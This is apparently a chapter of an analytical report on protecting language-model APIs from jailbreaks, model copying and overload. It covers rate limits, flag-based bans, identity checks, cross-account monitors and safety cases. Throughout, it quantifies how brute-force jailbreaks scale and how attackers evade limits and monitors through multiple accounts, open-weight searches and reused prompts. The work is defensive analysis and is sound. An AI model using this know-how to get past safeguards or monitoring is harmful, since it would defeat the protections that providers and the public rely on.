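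### What a limit counts, and for whom

A cap on requests counts a one-line question and a 200,000-token document equally. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives that model's price as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so having it read the document costs $1.60, while reading the question costs a small fraction of a cent. A cap on tokens accounts for the difference in length, and a cap on spending also accounts for the model's price. A cap on simultaneous requests limits how many answers the service produces for one customer at once.

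Operators usually combine several caps, and the tightest one determines the pace. Anthropic's Start tier allows a customer up to 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute on Fable 5.2. If each attempt uses 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the output cap allows only 200 attempts a minute. But refusals are often short. With 50-token answers, the output cap would allow 2,000 attempts a minute, so the tighter limit would be the input cap, which allows 1,000. An attacker who mostly gets refusals can therefore go faster than a customer who asks for long answers.

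The operator also has to decide whose requests to count together. *Rate Limiting and Velocity Checking*, a Coding Horror post by Jeff Atwood, co-founder of the programmers' site Stack Overflow, explains that a limit per account or key fails against someone who automates the creation of 100 accounts, while a limit per internet address can block many innocent people who share one. Stack Overflow had tests to keep out automated programs, but a bored human solved them as fast as possible to post spam. The site then limited new users to one question every ten minutes.

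An attacker can't get around the large API providers' query limits by creating more keys for the same project, because the providers count usage across keys. Anthropic applies its limits to the whole organisation, OpenAI to the organisation and its projects, and Google to the project.

An organisation-wide limit covers all of the reading assistant's readers together, so a single reader with a script could use most of the allowance. OpenAI advises firms that build on its API to set a daily, weekly or monthly limit for each of their users, with a hard cap or a manual review for anyone who exceeds it.

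### Current limits and their stated purpose

| Product and tier | Published limit |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Start tier | 4,000 requests, 500,000 input tokens and 100,000 output tokens a minute; $500 a month |
| GPT-6 Astra, Build tier | 5,000 requests and 1,000,000 tokens a minute; $500 a month |
| Gemini API, Tier 1 | $10 of use in any ten minutes, for accounts subject to the spending limit |
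| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 500 simultaneous requests |

These limits are far too high to stop a patient attacker, and the companies' stated reasons for them suggest that this was never their main purpose. OpenAI says its limits are meant to prevent abuse, share access fairly and manage the load on its servers. Its example of abuse is someone flooding the API to overload it. Google mentions fair use, abuse and performance. Anthropic wants to prevent abuse with little effect on ordinary customers and to reduce accidental overspending. "Abuse" could include jailbreaking, but none of the three companies gives jailbreaking as a reason for its limits.

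Limits also rise as a customer pays more. OpenAI automatically moves an organisation to its top standard tier once it has bought $500 of credit in total. That tier allows 40 million tokens a minute on Astra and up to $200,000 of use a month. Google's top tier requires $1,000 of spending and 30 days since the first successful payment. The waiting period hinders a well-funded attacker more than the payment does, because the attacker can't pay to skip it. Anthropic starts some new organisations below its published limits while they build a history, partly to prevent fraud and abuse.

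Consumer apps can set much stricter limits. Search Engine Journal reported that free users of Google's Gemini app could send five prompts a day to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google has since replaced. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would take about five and a half years.

In January 2025, DeepSeek did not limit users' request rate, although heavy traffic might delay answers, according to company documentation quoted on a software developer's weblog (Willison, 2025). It was the only hosted language model API Willison had seen without rate limits. DeepSeek now allows each account at most 500 simultaneous requests for V4 Pro and 2,500 for its faster model, whichever key the customer uses (DeepSeek, *Rate Limit & Isolation*).

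The new policy still has no stated cap per minute. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 500 simultaneous requests amount to 1,000 a minute. SiliconFlow's *rate limit and upgradation* describes stricter limits at a separate company that hosted two older DeepSeek models, R1 and V3. It limited all users to 30 requests an hour, and those who had not verified their identity to 100 a day. Each service sets its own limits, even for the same model, so an attacker can look for a host with looser ones. Because DeepSeek has published the weights of R1 and V3, someone with enough hardware can also run them without any limit.

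### The timetable and the bill for 10,000 attempts

With one account, the time an attack takes is the number of attempts divided by the permitted rate. The first two rows below assume 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens per attempt.

| Limit | Time for 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| 1,000 a minute, as GPT-6 Astra's token limit allows in the Build tier | 10 minutes |
| 200 a minute, as Fable 5.2's output limit allows in the Start tier | 50 minutes |
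| 50 a minute | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 1,000 a day | 10 days |
| 100 a day | 100 days |

At a limit of 50 queries a minute, an automated attack that needs thousands of queries can still finish in an afternoon. A daily cap slows the attacker much more because running the program overnight doesn't get around it. A cap of 100 queries a day gives the developer time to retrain a classifier or replace the model before the attack finishes, and the attacker may then have to start again.

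Those 10,000 attempts use 5 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens. At Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard prices, their cost varies a hundredfold between models.

| Model | Price per million tokens, input and output | Bill for 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 and $50 | $300 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 and $40 | $240 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 and $10 | $60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 and $0.50 | $3 |

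Short refusals would make it cheaper still. With answers of 50 tokens, the bill for Fable 5.2 would be $60.

Prices are a weak defence and are getting weaker. According to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026), OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest GPT-5.6 model by roughly 80% in July. That would have reduced the bill for the same attack from about $35 to $7. A price cut does not shorten the time an attack takes under a limit of 100 attempts a day. The attacker must also pay for a judge to identify the successful answers. When Hughes and colleagues attacked cheap models, grading the answers with GPT-4o made up 95% of the total cost, and the target's rate limit does not affect that expense.

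Monthly spending caps restrict a long attack more than per-minute limits do. The $500 monthly cap in Anthropic's Start tier covers about 20,800 attempts on Fable 5.2. At the limit of 200 attempts a minute, an attacker would reach the cap in about an hour and 45 minutes, then have to wait for the next month or get a higher cap. Over 30 days, the cap allows an average of about 700 attempts a day, while the per-minute limit alone would allow 288,000.

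These figures are for one forbidden request. Hughes and colleagues used 159, and making 10,000 attempts at each would cost up to $38,000 on Fable 5.2 and take up to 22 days at 50 attempts a minute. The actual cost and time would be lower, because the attacker can move on from a request once it succeeds. Limits are therefore a bigger obstacle to someone who wants many forbidden answers than to someone who wants one.

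### What a tenfold cut removes

The power law from the previous section gives an estimate of how much a stricter limit helps. Cutting the number of attempts *k* to a tenth multiplies the negative logarithm of the success rate by 10^b, so the new success rate is

S(k / 10) = S(k)^(10^b)

Schaeffer and colleagues fitted values of *b* between 0.256 and 0.492 to Hughes and colleagues' results. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, *b* was 0.312, so 10^b is about 2.05. A limit of 1,000 attempts should therefore reduce the attack success rate from 78%, the rate after 10,000 attempts, to 0.78^2.05, or about 60%. The measured rate after 1,000 attempts was 63%.

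| Model | Exponent *b* | Success after 10,000 | Calculated for 1,000 | Measured at 1,000 | Measured at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.492 | 95% | 85% | 85% | 64% |
| GPT-4o | 0.395 | 89% | 74% | 74% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.312 | 78% | 60% | 63% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.256 | 50% | 28% | 30% | 11% |

The match is close partly because the exponents come from the same attacks. The models are also old, but Gray Swan's results for the newer Claude Opus 4.5 imply a similar exponent of about 0.37.

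Cutting the number of attempts tenfold lowers the success rate on GPT-4o mini by only 10 percentage points, because most of the forbidden requests needed far fewer than 1,000 attempts. Hughes and colleagues found 53% to 71% of their jailbreaks of the Claude and GPT models within the first 100 attempts, compared with 22% to 30% for the Gemini models. The same cut therefore removes a larger share of the successes on Gemini. Zhang and colleagues found an even sharper division between requests. Some succeeded on nearly every try, so no practical query limit would stop them, while many others succeeded only rarely.

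A rate limit is most useful behind a safeguard that already stops nearly every attempt. If an attack works once in 100 tries, an attacker limited to 100 tries a day, working at a steady pace, has a 50% chance of succeeding within 17 hours. If it works once in 10,000 tries, the attacker needs 69 days to reach the same chance.

The power law may also understate how much a limit helps against very long attacks. Once the exponent reaches 2, as it did in Biroli's long attacks on small models, a tenfold cut in queries could multiply the share of requests that fail by as much as 100. But by then nearly all the requests have already succeeded, so only a severe limit would stop many of them.

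The case for query limits against jailbreaks rests mainly on calculations like these, which are based on attacks made without query limits. The calculations probably overstate the protection, because people change their methods when attempts are scarce. Hughes and colleagues, for example, altered prompts at random, which makes sense with 10,000 attempts but would be a poor use of 100. A better test would give similar groups of attackers different daily limits on the same product and compare how many succeed, and how soon.

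### Jailbreaks that need few attempts

A more efficient attack can cancel out a stricter limit. When Hughes and colleagues combined their random changes with a prompt containing 100 examples of a model complying with harmful requests, they needed 274 attempts instead of 6,000 to reach 74% success on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 100 attempts a day, that shortens the attack from 60 days to less than three. Because the combined prompts are much longer, a cap on total tokens rather than requests would restore some of the delay.

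Skilled people also need fewer attempts than a random search. In Anthropic's public challenge in February 2025, participants started about 80 chats per hour of work. A limit of 50 chats a minute would not have slowed them, but a limit of 100 a day would have stopped each of them after about an hour and a quarter of work. Daily caps can therefore hinder people as well as programs.

A query limit does not help against a jailbreak that works on the first try. No limit that leaves a product usable would have prevented the bypass that Amazon's researchers found in Claude Fable 5.

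An attacker can also search for prompts on a model with open weights or a service with higher limits, then try only the best candidates on the intended target. The target's limit doesn't apply to the thousands of attempts made elsewhere. Many candidates will fail on the target because products differ in their training and filters. But if one in 100 works, the attacker needs about 100 attempts on average, or about a day under a limit of 100 a day.

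An attacker who has found a working prompt can reuse it. Hughes and colleagues found that their successful prompts produced a harmful answer again about 20% of the time, so a repeat takes about five attempts on average. A query limit slows the search for a jailbreak much more than its later use, and someone who gets the prompt from another person doesn't need to search.

### Overload, overspending and copying

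Rate limits protect more reliably against attacks that need many queries to do damage. OWASP, the security non-profit, groups several of these under "Unbounded Consumption", one of its ten main risks for language model applications. These attacks include overloading a service, running up its operator's bill and querying a model enough to copy it.

To prevent overload, providers limit how quickly a customer's traffic can grow as well as how much traffic the customer can send. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, reaching 40 million tokens a minute would take about two and a quarter hours. A customer whose traffic rises too quickly can receive an error even while below the ordinary limits. The restriction protects other customers from a sudden flood of requests, whether an attacker or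 a faulty program causes it.

A spending cap protects the operator's money, but it can also let an attacker take the product offline. Suppose the reading assistant runs on Fable 5.2 in the Start tier with no limit per reader, and one reader's script uses the full allowance of input and output tokens. That costs $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day. Anthropic's $500 cap stops the spending after about an hour, but the assistant then stops working for everyone until the next month, unless the owner obtains a higher cap.

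A limit of 100 requests a day per reader would keep this script's cost to $2.40 a day, at 500 tokens of input and 500 of output per request. The owner also needs a token limit, because 100 requests with 200,000 tokens of input each would cost $160 for the input alone. Google's limit over a rolling ten minutes is less disruptive, because service can resume after a short wait. OpenAI lets customers choose between an alert that leaves the service running and a hard limit that stops it.

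Copying a model also takes many queries. Collecting a million 500-token answers to train a copy of Fable 5.2 would take three and a half days at 200 queries a minute and 27 years at 100 a day. With 500-token prompts, the queries would cost $24,000, far above the Start tier's monthly cap. A tenfold cut in queries also leaves a copier with a tenth of the answers, but it may reduce a jailbreaker's success rate only slightly. Query limits still give only partial protection, because even a small set of answers can be useful for training and a copier can spread the queries over many accounts.

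## Multiple accounts, bans and the cost to ordinary users

With a limit of 100 attempts a day per account, an attacker needs 100 days to make 10,000 attempts from one account, but only two days from 50. The tokens cost about $240 on Claude Fable 5.2 in both cases, so the only extra expense is the 49 additional accounts. The limit's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the provider can tell which accounts belong to the same person.

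### Copying Claude through fraudulent accounts

The best public evidence of how many accounts an organisation can obtain comes from attempts to copy models rather than jailbreak them. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese developers collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax collected over 13 million of these exchanges, Moonshot AI over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once, and new accounts replaced the ones Anthropic banned.

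The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which could have fit within a week under a cap of 100 a day per account.

None of the three developers had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Outsiders can't verify Anthropic's claim about who was responsible, and the accused companies are its competitors. But Anthropic can count the accounts on its own service even if it is wrong about who ran them.

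Requests per account varied widely among the later cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. That is roughly 850 a day per account, so a daily cap of 100 per account would have cut the total to about 350,000 a day unless Alibaba found more accounts. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days through 5,380 accounts, or five or six a day per account. Any daily cap low enough to affect this traffic would have been too low for ordinary customers.

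A jailbreaker needs far fewer accounts than these companies had. An organised criminal group should be able to get fifty, though a curious amateur may find that too much trouble.

### Counting flags and banning accounts

A rate limit counts a failed attack the same as any other request. A provider can instead count the requests that its safeguards block, and ban an account that has too many of them.

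Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.001, the safeguards flag every failure, and the provider bans an account at its 20th flag. The chance that an account succeeds before the ban is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^20 ≈ 2%

The attacker therefore needs about 50 accounts on average, or 35 for an even chance of success. The average number of attempts is still 1,000, and their tokens cost $24 on Fable 5.2. If each new account costs $5 in fees and effort, 50 accounts add $250 to the total.

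More generally, if the safeguards flag a share *q* of failures and the ban comes after *F* flags, each account lasts about F / q attempts. When *p* is small, the average number of accounts is roughly

q / (p × F)

If the safeguards flag only half of the failures, the attacker needs about 25 accounts instead of 50. If they flag every failure and *p* is ten times smaller, the attacker needs 500. Bans, like rate limits, are therefore most useful when the safeguards already stop nearly every attempt.

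Bans can also stop someone who already has a working jailbreak, whereas rate limits do little to stop them. Suppose a cyberattack takes 200 exchanges with the model and the monitors recognise only 3% of them as harmful. The chance that all 200 go undetected is 0.97^200, or about 0.2%. If staff confirmed each detection and banned the account at once, the attacker would lose about six accounts before finishing. The same monitors would have only a 3% chance of detecting someone who needed a single answer.

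OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a process that warns organisations before banning them. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly reaches a high threshold gets an error and a warning email. If the requests continue past a set time, usually seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. OpenAI may also temporarily cut off API customers' access to models if their suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a threshold.

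#### The same rule for harmless users

Suppose a harmless reader sends the reading assistant 100 requests a day, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.5% of them. On average, the reader gets a flag every two days and reaches 20 flags in 40 days. Unless flags expire, the reader will eventually be banned.

If flags expire after seven days, this reader will have three or four at any one time. Assuming that false positives occur independently, the chance of having 20 in a given week is about one in a billion. Some other users remain in trouble:

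| Source of the requests | False flags a day | Time to 20 flags without expiry | Chance of 20 flags in a given week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader with 100 requests a day | 0.5 | 40 days | About one in a billion |
| Chemist with 100 requests a day, 3.4% wrongly flagged | 3.4 | 6 days | About 80% |
| Agent with 2,000 requests a day | 10 | 2 days | Nearly 100% |
| 500 people behind one address, 10 requests each a day | 25 | Less than a day | Nearly 100% |

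The chemist's rate is the rate at which Anthropic's first classifiers blocked harmless chemistry questions. Newer classifiers make fewer mistakes, but false positives still tend to affect the same people repeatedly, because someone whose work resembles an attack will probably keep doing similar work.

Measuring the share of requests that are flagged, instead of the number, would help the agent, since 0.5% is low however many requests it sends. It would help the chemist less, and a share is easier to manipulate than a count.

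Expiry also helps the attacker, who can now fail 19 times in any seven days without a ban. At that pace, 1,000 attempts on one account take about a year. This seems a good trade-off for the provider, since the rule still slows a single account severely and spares almost all ordinary users. But an attacker with 50 accounts again needs only about a week.

### Finding one attacker behind many accounts

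A provider that can't prevent multiple accounts can look for signs that they are being used together. Researchers studying image classifiers had already considered judging a series of queries instead of each query alone. An attacker who wants a classifier to mistake a dog for a cat typically submits thousands of slightly altered copies of one picture. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) described a system that stored each user's queries for a limited time and compared every new picture with the 50 most similar ones in that user's history. If their average similarity passed a threshold, the system flagged an attack and the provider could cancel the account. The threshold would have flagged 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

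Chen and colleagues measured how many accounts an attacker would need. Two standard attacks always succeeded eventually, but one set off an average of 288 detections per success and the other 6,377. Both were detected on average once every 51 queries, almost the fastest rate possible for a method that needs 50 earlier pictures. Disguising the queries reduced detections, but versions of the slower attack still set off at least 100.

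This method kept a separate history for each user. *Blacklight* (2020), which presents a later defence for image classifiers, criticises it for catching only a small proportion of an attack's queries, which could allow a persistent attacker with several accounts to succeed. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that both defences can wrongly flag a series of similar but harmless pictures, such as stills from a security camera, as an attack.

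#### Language models

Requests to a language model are harder to compare, because two requests can serve the same purpose without sharing any words. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor built to catch attackers who divide a cyberattack among several accounts. The monitor scores how suspicious each request is, then groups it with similar requests from other accounts. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model reads them together and decides whether they are part of an attack.

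They tested the monitor on simulated traffic, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Each conversation alone | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Each conversation alone | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

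The new monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier and added almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. Brown and colleagues designed it for divided attacks, but it also caught ordinary jailbreaks because people reused variants of the same jailbreak on different accounts. The method is therefore relevant to brute-force attacks, which consist almost entirely of variants.

The method isn't ready to block requests automatically on a large service. Refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations would mean 14,700 mistakes a day on a service with a million such conversations, whereas Anthropic's production classifiers refuse about 0.05% of real traffic. The method's advantage over ordinary monitoring also narrowed when harmless traffic became very large, and attacks on a real service are much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. The test used a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, and a stronger one might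 make fewer mistakes.

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, used real chatbot conversations to study model copying through many accounts. Khilar's monitor looked for groups of accounts whose questions were unusual in the same way, compared with groups of ordinary users in earlier weeks. In a final test on 17 weeks of fresh data, versions of the monitor caught simple campaigns by 50 accounts in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms about 2% of the time. Monitors that judged each account separately had caught almost none in earlier tests.

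Honest users can also appear coordinated. Hundreds of students ask about the same problems before a homework deadline, and a company may test a model from several accounts. When Khilar simulated honest teams running a standard maths test from three or ten accounts, one version of the monitor raised a false alarm about 80% of the time.

Khilar also proves a limit on any monitor that sees only the queries. Let π be the chance that, in a week without a campaign, some honest group sends exactly the kind of queries the campaign would send. A monitor that catches the campaign with probability *d* must also flag that honest group with probability *d*, because it can't tell them apart. False alarms then occur in at least π × d of such weeks. If the provider tolerates false alarms in a share α of weeks, it follows that

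d ≤ α / π

With α = 1% and π = 10%, no monitor of this kind can catch the campaign more than 10% of the time. Moonshot's relay may be close to this case, since its questions came from real customers.

Detection also depends on the attackers' share of all accounts, which was 14% to 50% in the main tests. Khilar found no usable detector once that share fell to 2.5%, and 50 accounts on a service with 100,000 would be 0.05%. The monitor did much better when it started from a lead. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, it found 96% to 100% of the full set, though its thresholds were tuned on the test itself and the campaign's size was known in advance. A provider will probably get more from query monitoring by using it to extend a lead from payment or network records than by searching all its users.

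### Identity checks

Getting 50 accounts is much harder if each one requires a different person's passport. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company asks some users for a passport, driving licence or national identity card, and sometimes for a live selfie. It may ask when a user tries to use certain capabilities or during a routine check. It also requires identity checks for accounts that show signs of abuse, such as reselling Claude, and bans those that don't complete them.

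OpenAI announced an ID check for organisations in April 2025. Singh reported in Business Standard that one person's ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, and that not every organisation would qualify. Under such a rule, an attacker who wanted 50 verified organisations would need ID from 50 people, or would have to spend about 12 years verifying them with one person's ID. OpenAI has since extended verification to more of its products. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a customer may have to verify a business, a person or both, depending on the product or model.

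These checks also make bans more effective, because the provider can refuse a banned person a second account. They can't prevent an attacker from using someone else's identity, but they raise the price of an account far more than requiring a phone number does.

Identity checks reduce honest users' privacy. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that some users feared Anthropic would store their data and use it for other purposes. Anthropic denies this and says that its contractor Persona holds the images, that Anthropic staff look at them only when needed, for example to review an appeal, and that it does not train its models on the documents or selfies. Those precautions are sensible, but linking a passport to an account can still reveal who asked an embarrassing medical question or criticised a government.

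Monitoring across accounts also reduces users' privacy, since the provider has to keep their queries and compare them with other people's. Chen and colleagues limited this loss of privacy by storing a compressed numerical description of each picture instead of the picture. A provider can also delete the history after a few days, but then it will miss slower attacks.

Some people can't pass an identity check. Anthropic accepts only physical, unexpired government documents with a photo. It refuses digital driving licences, student cards and temporary paper IDs, so someone waiting for a replacement passport may have nothing suitable, and a refugee may have to wait much longer. These people are no more likely to be attackers than anyone else. A provider excludes fewer of them if it requires the check only for its riskiest functions.

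### Other people's mistakes

Limiting or banning users by internet address or organisation can punish people for what others do. If a university's 500 students and staff share one address, a limit of 100 requests a day allows each person an average of one request every five days. If the provider sets a higher limit but counts flags by address, 10 requests a day from each person would produce about 25 false flags a day, enough to get everyone banned on the first day.

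The reading assistant faces the same problem when it is itself a customer of a model provider. Suppose its 10,000 readers each send five requests a day, and the provider wrongly flags 0.5% of those requests. The assistant then gets 250 flags a day and reaches 20 in about two hours. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, the company bases its warnings to API customers on violations across their whole account, and it sometimes puts an entire organisation, including members in good standing, on hold for unusual activity.

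If the assistant used a separate identifier for each reader, as OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends, each reader would get a false flag only once every 40 days. But a wrongly blocked reader could lose access to GPT-5 through the assistant for good, because OpenAI states that it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier and expects its customers to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts.

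Outside researchers are especially exposed to bans, because a good test of a safeguard looks like an attack. Someone who tried 100 variants of a forbidden request would reach 20 flags within minutes on a well-protected product. Anthropic has also tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited these routes most often. That is a reasonable response to fraud, but it also affects many of the people who might report a weakness.

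### Reducing the burden

Providers can soften these effects in several ways, each of which helps different people.

| Measure | Who benefits most | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Tiered limits | Established customers and their agents | New users start with little access |
| Expiring flags | People with occasional false positives | Allows a slow attack |
| Appeals | People banned by mistake | They lose access while they wait |
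| Verified researcher access | Researchers at recognised institutions | Independent researchers may not qualify |

Tiered limits work well against an attacker who has just opened many accounts. If each new account is limited to 10 requests a day in its first month instead of 100, an attacker with 50 new accounts can make 500 requests a day instead of 5,000, and 10,000 attempts take 20 days instead of two. Long-standing customers are unaffected, and a company that runs agents can qualify for a higher limit.

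Appeals correct mistaken bans that the other measures fail to prevent, but only after the ban takes effect, and reviewing them takes considerable staff time. Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 and received 35,000 appeals. In the first half of 2026, it banned 11.4 million accounts, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. Reviewing those 2026 appeals at ten minutes each would take about 66,000 hours, or six months' work for about 70 people. Anthropic warns users that replies currently take longer than normal.

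The 42,000 reversals amount to 0.4% of the bans, but the share of mistaken bans could be higher because many people with a good case never appeal. Reviewers reversed about 11% of the bans that users appealed. Applying that rate to all 11.4 million bans would overstate the mistakes, because the owners of fraudulent accounts have less reason to appeal. The share of successful appeals has tripled from about 3% in the second half of 2025, when Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans after 52,000 appeals. The company may have made more mistakes in 2026, or its reviewers may have become more lenient. It could find out by having people review a random sample of bans, whether or not the users had appealed.

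Even when a false positive doesn't lead to a ban, it can take time to correct. OpenAI lets users mark an answer with a thumbs-down, but this doesn't immediately lift a check on the account. If the check keeps blocking harmless requests, the user has to write to support with details such as the exact message, the time and the model.

Expiring flags are the best of the four for most people, because they prevent wrongful bans without any action by the user. They do little for a chemist or security researcher whose work triggers the classifier every day and who therefore needs an exemption. OpenAI lets eligible biology researchers at approved organisations apply for trusted access, which helps a university laboratory but not someone who tests models at home. A provider could also let any identified person register a test in advance, giving the account, the dates and the kind of safeguard under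 test. It could then suspend automatic bans for that account, as OpenAI did for the UK AI Security Institute's testers, while its classifiers still blocked dangerous answers.

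## How the measures work together

However many weaknesses a company finds and repairs, it still has to decide whether the product is safe enough to release. A jailbreak that takes experts seven hours to find may be acceptable in some products, depending on what an attacker could do with it.

A developer can make the decision by writing a safety case. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, uses a British defence standard's definition of a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The developer can argue that a weak model couldn't help an attacker much, but the argument for a model with dangerous abilities has to rest on the safeguards.

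### A safety case, step by step

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out such an argument for an imaginary developer. The developer has to show that its assistant, with safeguards on, adds no more expected harm than a chosen limit, T.

The developer first measures how much effort it takes to get harmful answers from the model. Specialists write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need. Hired testers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how many answers each tester has obtained after each hour of work. The developer doesn't ban testers during this test. A separate team measures how long it takes to get around a ban, and the developer adds that time to a tester's hours whenever the tester would have been banned.

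The developer then estimates how many attackers this effort would deter. The expected harm per year is

harm = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* the damage from each success, f(t) the distribution of the time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) the chance that an attempt lasting *t* hours succeeds. Safeguards make the same project take longer. If an attacker needs *r* answers and would work through *Q* an hour with an unprotected model, the project takes r/Q hours without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) with them, where E(r) is the evasion time estimated from the tests. The developer subtracts the harm expected if the assistant didn't exist, and compares the remainder with T.

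Suppose 100 people a year set out to publish a guide to every ending in the reading assistant's catalogue. Reading the books takes 400 hours, and questioning an unprotected assistant takes 100. The share of people willing to spend at least *t* hours is e^(−t/200), so about 14 people finish without the assistant and 61 finish with an unprotected one. If safeguards add 190 hours to the questioning, 23 finish, about 10 more than without the assistant. An owner who had set T at 10 extra guides a year could release the protected assistant, but with almost no margin.

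| Change to the assumptions | Extra guides a year |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Attackers are twice as patient | 12 |
| Attackers get past the safeguards in half the time | 24 |
| The assistant itself doubles the number of people who try | 33 |
| Someone posts a jailbreak that works at once | 47 |

In this example, an error about attackers' patience changes the harm little, but an error about evasion time more than doubles it. The fourth row departs from the model's assumption that the number of attempts is the same whether or not the assistant exists, which seems doubtful for a famous product. Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and they warn that very cautious estimates could burden companies with false alarms. The method also doesn't determine what T should be.

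### Do hired attackers resemble real ones?

The evasion time is measured using hired testers, so the case depends on them being at least as good as the attackers they stand in for. Clymer and colleagues want contractors with proven skill who earn a bonus for breaking the safeguards and own no shares in the developer. The developer drops those who do much worse than the rest. Testers may use anything a real attacker could, including jailbreaks bought on black markets.

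For a lone novice, this is a reasonable and probably cautious substitute, because the UK AI Security Institute expects novices to need far longer than its experts. Testers in this design can also start with the easiest requests and receive a score for each answer, which a real attacker can't do.

The evidence on cost is less reassuring. The safety case defines a novice as someone with less than $30,000 to spend, but FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks of two leading models reached an estimated cost of only $14,000, so some novices could afford to search for longer.

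The comparison is weakest in two other respects. It matches individual testers with individual attackers, but after release thousands of people search for jailbreaks at once, and a novice needs only one of them to publish one. The case also assumes, based on expert judgement, that the assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices along one path to harm. This assumption may be defensible for some biological threats, but it is hard to believe for cyberattacks, where organised groups already operate. Such groups can use illegal methods that testers can't, and the 24,000 fraudulent accounts used to copy Claude show the scale an organisation can reach.

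### After release

Clymer and colleagues address published jailbreaks by continuing the test as long as the product is on sale, perhaps through a bounty. If the estimated risk is on track to exceed T, the developer has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access.

The one-month period was chosen arbitrarily, then checked with a simulation in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes every safeguard useless. Risk didn't pass the threshold until three months later, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. The three-month result depends on example settings, so a real developer would have to run the simulation with its own estimates.

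The argument fails for harm that takes only a few answers or a few days. An attacker who needs one working exploit may finish before the developer reads the report. Clymer and colleagues leave these fast threats as an open question, which is a serious gap for products that can find software flaws.

### Do layers multiply?

Developers often justify several layers of protection by multiplying their failure rates. Two layers that each miss 5% of attacks would together miss 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, if their failures were independent. If the same attacks defeat both, they miss 5%. In between, with a correlation ρ between the two layers' failures, the joint rate is

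0.0025 + ρ × 0.0475

A correlation of only 0.1 nearly triples the joint rate, to 0.73%.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often safeguards miss the same actions, using 560 actions by AI agents that should have been blocked. Two language models that checked the actions each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but both missed 5.2%. That implies a correlation of about 0.43 between their misses. With that correlation, two layers that each miss 5% of attacks would both miss 2.3%, roughly midway between the 0.25% expected if their misses were independent and the 5% expected if they were identical. Using models from different companies brought no clear benefit.

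Combining a list of fixed rules with a model worked better. The rules alone missed 13.4% and one of the models alone missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. But the rules missed 53% of the actions in a set they weren't written for, so a layer can miss independently of the others and still be of little use. Nobody tested these safeguards against attacks adapted to them.

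In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested adaptive attacks on seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an old open model with weak safety training. They first attacked each layer separately and predicted that the whole stack would fail on the requests where every layer had failed. Then they attacked the whole stack.

| Configuration | Successful attacks, predicted | Successful attacks, measured | Harmless requests refused, measured |
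|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers, without the main classifier | 47% | 57% | 82% |
| Main classifier alone | – | 3% | 26% |
| All seven layers | 2% | 2% | 83% |

The best of the six weaker layers let through 65% on its own, so adding the other five helped a little. Adding all six to the main classifier brought no detectable gain in security, but it raised refusals of harmless requests from 26% to 83%, compared with the 60% that the separate tests had predicted. Those harmless requests deliberately resembled harmful ones, and current models are much stronger, so these rates don't apply to today's products. The experiment is still good evidence that a company should attack the assembled product and measure its refusals instead of combining figures for the parts.

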